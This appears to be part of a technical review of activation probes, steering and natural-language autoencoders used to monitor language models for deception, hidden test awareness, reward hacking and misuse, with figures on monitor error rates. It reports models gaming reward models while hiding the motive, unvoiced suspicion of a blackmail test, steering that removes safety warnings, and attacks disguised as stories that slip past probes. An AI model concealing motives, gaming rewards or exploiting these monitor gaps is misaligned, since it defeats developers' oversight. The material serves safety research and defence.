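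A probe can predict a model's answers perfectly without reading what causes them. Suppose a persona prompt sets two coordinates of the activation, r and g, to 1, and both are 0 without it. The model answers "true" exactly when g is 1 and doesn't use r. A probe that reads r and a probe that reads g both predict every answer, and recording more activations can't distinguish them because r and g are always equal. An intervention can. If we set r to 0 and leave g alone, the answers stay the same, which shows that r doesn't cause them.

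If further training changed only g, the model's answers would change but a probe on r would give the same reading. The causal question therefore matters even to someone who only wants to detect a behaviour.

Removing a direction can also miss a real cause, because the model may hold a second copy of the information in another direction or compute it again in later layers. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident that the persona effect is real but less sure of the mechanism. The result is therefore evidence against a causal role for the particular directions the probes found, but it doesn't establish that the models answer without using any representation of truth.

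Adding a direction to the activations instead tests whether the addition is enough to change behaviour, but a large addition may work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's truth judgements almost as much with a direction learned from probable and improbable text as with one learned from true and false statements.

Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. Gemma's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99% as the strength of this steering went from −6% to +6% of an activation's average length. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose this range after seeing the results, but that choice can hardly explain such a large change. Steering could also make the villain persona choose a harmless task, which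 counts against the idea that the direction merely strengthens obedience to the persona prompt.

The same methods produced no comparable swing on Qwen, so there is no evidence that the Qwen probe has a causal role, even though it predicted preferences better than the Gemma probe. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering at a single layer may work differently in a model like Qwen, which sends each token through only some of its components.

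The direction on Gemma also affects behavior other than choosing between tasks. A 5% push on all tokens raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. In another test, a prompt asked for help with an email in which an executive tips off a friend about a secret acquisition. A push on the words describing the tip-off suppressed the warning the model would otherwise have given. When harmless versions of such prompts were pushed the other way, the model raised invented ethical concerns 49% of the time.

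Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy in one model. They based their conclusions on out-of-distribution tests, although they picked the layer for detection by cross-validation on the training data. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed, a result they attribute partly to the data. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection, so one cannot find the cause of a behaviour by choosing a probe for its detection score.

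They measured whether steering changed how the model judged a text and whether it changed what the model did. The two measures sometimes disagreed outright. Steering along a direction can therefore change whether a model judges a conversation to be deceptive without making the model deceive. Likewise, it could change how a model judges a value without changing the model's tendency to act on that value.

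### Readers that need no concept labels

For all these probes, a researcher had to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't require this. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

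The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean activation every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning started.

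Researchers used a method that describes activations in words to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. In one run, the model declined and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

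Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the description at each one. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Two of 50 internal coding sessions also did, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

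The measure counts a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so it is sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted because of errors alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested. When they steered the model towards awareness of testing, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they steered the model away. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

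An audit of a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and conceal this motive, came closer to detecting a value. Reward models are the automatic graders used in training, and one supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor equipped with a sparse autoencoder could identify the motive without seeing the organism's training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and not the motive behind them.

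The method's main advantage over a probe is that nobody had to think of the label "exploits reward models" beforehand. The choice of layer still mattered. An autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model revealed particular habits but never the motive. Both copies also started from the organism's weights, so they had already learned about the supposed flaws from its training documents.

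### Errors of a reader without labels

These readers are trained without labels, so they avoid the most common failure of probes, in which a shortcut feature substitutes for the label. But the prompt for their initial training summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be thinking about, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases. About 95% of the training text also resembled ordinary documents rather than conversations with an assistant.

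The verbalizer is a language model, and may add conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose an activation represents only that a question is a multiple-choice problem in chemistry. The verbalizer could write "evaluation" because such questions usually come from evaluations. It described one text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, and this description counted as test-aware. Probes for test awareness had often tracked format too. The steering experiment answers part of this objection, since it shifted the model's internal representation of being tested, but it can't show how often the model represents this without steering.

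The descriptions also contain many falsehoods. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All these checks relied on comparing claims with the text the model had read, and there is no equivalent source for checking claims about what the model believes or wants.

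Omissions are harder to notice. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and training rewards a description for how much variance it explains, regardless of whether that variance matters to an auditor. A description could therefore score well but omit a faint signal of a hidden goal. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for an implanted backdoor, which other methods can sometimes detect.

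Intervening on activations can partly check whether a description captures something the model acts on. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of one activation, replacing the reward with a penalty. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random perturbation. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was acting on, although the behaviour was fragile and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

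Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer for a 2,000-token reply would take a million tokens. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the autoencoder to suggest explanations for a few puzzling transcripts, then test those explanations by other means.

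## Probes in deployed systems

Developers have put probes into products mainly because probes need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. A linear probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many. A developer can therefore run a probe on every conversation, including kinds that nobody thought to include in a test set.

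### From short prompts to a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained them on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed user prompts. The training set had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. The task is hard because a request to exploit a flaw in code can look much like a request to find the flaw and fix it.

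Every test set differed from the training data. The short harmless prompts, for example, included coding requests from a different Google product. For the long prompts, the researchers surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on separate validation data to minimize a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The last column of the table gives the same weighted average for the test sets, including several not listed in the table.

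| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
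| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because harmless tokens lowered the average score. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9994, nearly the same as the −1 average with no attack.

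An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must add up to 1, so a long prompt can make it fail too. If each attack token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, 50 attack tokens hold 89% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Using the highest token score in the prompt avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any token can trigger one. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. One of the probes that used the highest score flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

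The rolling attention probe combines the two methods by computing a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then taking the highest average. A single odd token has less influence, and text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the attack. Although Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on short data, it missed just 3% of the long attacks. The middle-layer activations therefore still carried a usable signal of an attack in very long prompts, which the simpler probes lost when they combined the tokens.

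Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. It also cut the share of multi-turn attacks the probe missed from 36% to 29%, so varied data helped a little with a change in the inputs other than length.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful programs, to test about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.5%, and the search found the use of maximums by itself. Because the score that guided the search included some long prompts, success on long prompts is weaker evidence of generalization for this probe than for the rolling probe.

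No design solved the other shifts. The rolling probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The linear probe that used the highest running average missed 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the rolling probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes. On a group of public datasets, the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. But poor training can't explain the linear probe's sharp drop in performance on long prompts, because the same probe detected 86% of the short attacks.

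### Why a good AUROC doesn't make a usable monitor

The rolling probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, or 7,000 in every million. Whether a developer can live with that depends on how many real attacks are among the flags. If π is the share of all cases that are positive, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of a probe's flags that are correct. According to the corrected figure, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a model deceives its user in one response out of 10,000, a million responses will include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe will catch about 73 of them. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.7% of the flags will be correct, so a reviewer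 would read about 138 flagged responses for each real case.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on π. It also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, although only very low rates are useful for detecting rare events. Suppose the scores of deceptive and honest responses form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 83 of the 100 deceptive responses and raises 9,999 false alarms. With a threshold strict enough to reduce the false alarms to 100, it catches only 33.

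For half its flags to be correct, the deception probe would need a false-positive rate of about one in 14,000 while still catching as many lies. A tester would have to run the probe on about 41,000 honest responses without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. A benchmark with a few hundred honest replies is too small to tell a usable monitor from one that would raise more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

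Kramár and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they chose their error weights. They first gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they later settled on. With that weight, the rolling probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short requests, but it missed 17% of short attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones. They judged the misses too frequent and raised the weight.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second check

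Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by using the probe only to select cases for further review. In the deception example, the probe would pass 10,072 responses, about 1% of the total, to a slower and more accurate monitor. If that monitor confirmed 90% of the deceptive responses it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, 66 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 0.7% to 40%.

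This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the honest responses that the probe wrongly flags are also harder for the second monitor to classify, and it wrongly confirms 10% of them, precision is only 6%. The second monitor also can't catch the 27 deceptive responses that the probe missed. The probe's threshold should therefore be loose, which is acceptable because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone.

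Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds to combine a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and asks Flash about the cases in between. The best version had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The share of queries sent to Flash was reported as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Sending Flash a larger share raised the error, since the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. The error bars overlap, so it is uncertain whether the combination has a lower error than Flash alone, though it is clearly cheaper. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

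Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's system, which screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads both the user's request and the model's reply, and scores the conversation at every token while the model writes. The probe is linear but uses activations from all layers. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

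A probe that works during the reply needs an unusual kind of training, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position t in proportion to

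exp(z_t/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A position that scores 3 then counts 148 times as much as one that scores −2. The probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards, none of whom had contributed training data. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier but did worse when it read fewer layers. It also made different mistakes, and its scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another language-model classifier's scores did. This lower correlation is useful because a second stage needs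 to catch what the first one misses.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a shadow deployment of the full system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a language-model classifier on everything, and it would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

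The refusal figure is an upper limit on false alarms, but nobody knows how many harmful requests in that month's traffic got through. The evidence on misses comes from paid attackers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no single method that worked on all eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 1.7, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to break, though it does suggest that the large saving came without a large loss of protection.

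Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The Gemini results are less encouraging, since attacks rewritten as stories got past the rolling probe twice as often as they got past Flash. The two probes differ in subject, number of layers read, and whether they see the reply, so either result may be specific to its system. In earlier work on monitors that use little compute, Anthropic cautioned against trusting such a system's measured performance before testing it against attackers who adapt to it.

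### Setting the threshold on local traffic

A threshold chosen on one collection of text can be badly wrong on another, as happened with several of the harm and deception probes. Recalibration means choosing the threshold again with data from the system where the probe will be used. A developer who wants to flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges can score 100,000 recent harmless exchanges and set the threshold just below the 50th-highest score.

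When harmful exchanges are rare, this requires almost no labels. Even if ten of the 100,000 were harmful and all ten scored near the top, the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. Choosing the threshold that maximizes accuracy, as Azaria and Mitchell did for their truth classifier, does require labelled examples.

A threshold set on one dataset can produce a different refusal rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set two of Anthropic's earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the public chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. These lower rates favoured users, but the rates could have exceeded 0.1% on traffic with more chemistry questions.

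Recalibration changes only how often the probe flags requests. It can't fix a probe that ranks harmless cases above harmful ones, and it doesn't show how many harmful cases fall below the new threshold. A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. If chemists sent 1% of the queries and received all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of their harmless requests. This is a realistic concern because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

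A single threshold may not suit every step of an AI agent's task. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in simulated households and shops where they could cheat. It combined activation scores with the model's uncertainty and features of the decision the model faced, and found that activation scores alone weren't enough to deal with the cheating.

### Monitors for reward hacking

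Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developer wanted, for instance by copying the answer key. It is a promising target for probes because it is so common. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire report reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents. They counted broadly, including attempts in which a model reasoned about hidden tests or reproduced a solution from memory.

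A probe's flags are much more reliable when hacking is this common. If 500,000 of one million attempts involved hacking, a probe with the deception probe's error rates would catch 366,000 of the hacks and raise 5,000 false alarms, so 98.7% of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates, only 0.7% of flags were correct when one response in 10,000 was deceptive.

Goodfire found its signal by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the resulting direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-translation program that hid information it would need later. These texts have little in common with the code examples except gaming a measure, so the direction is less likely to track only wording.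 But because both texts describe cheating, a probe along this direction might also react when a model reviews someone else's cheating or writes a test to prevent it.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that language-model monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. It proposes using them to pause a training run when hacking starts and to find broken tasks that reward hacking. The main argument for a probe here is scale. One investigation by Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read and very expensive to process with a second language model. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe could raise up to 4.8 million false alarms on that many transcripts.

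A monitor used during training also has to keep working as the model changes. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built one from a small set of variables that summarize how a coding model's activations develop as it writes. Its training data contained no hacks produced by a model. The unchanged monitor still detected and located hacking in a later version of the model, after reinforcement learning had made hacking more frequent. This transfer is useful, but it is from one version of a model to a later one, and Tsatsos's harm probes also handled that kind of change better than a change of data. Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for monitors in general.

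In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small model learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic grader. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. The model had learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would do better on subtle ones.

### Confirmed examples of misuse and of deception

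Developers can improve a misuse filter after release because they keep receiving new examples. People who want help with an attack have to describe it somewhere in the conversation, even if they disguise it, so a specialist can read the exchange and decide whether it was harmful. Each confirmed attack can then become training data. Developers can also produce examples in bulk. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic generates training conversations from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic can revise these rules when a new threat appears.

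Deception by the model itself provides far fewer examples. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, reviewers would have to check ten million random responses to find 1,000 cases. Checking only the responses the probe flags would reduce that to about 138,000, but the probe could already detect every case found this way, so training on them would do little for the kinds it misses. Users who have been deceived don't know to report it, either.

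A reviewer can see that a request asks for malware, but often can't tell from a response whether a false answer is a lie, because that depends on what the model believed. Developers can write artificial examples of deception as easily as artificial attacks, and the probes that caught sabotaging agents were trained largely on such examples. But while confirmed cases of misuse from real traffic show developers where their artificial attacks were wrong, they may have almost no confirmed cases of deception to compare with their artificial examples.
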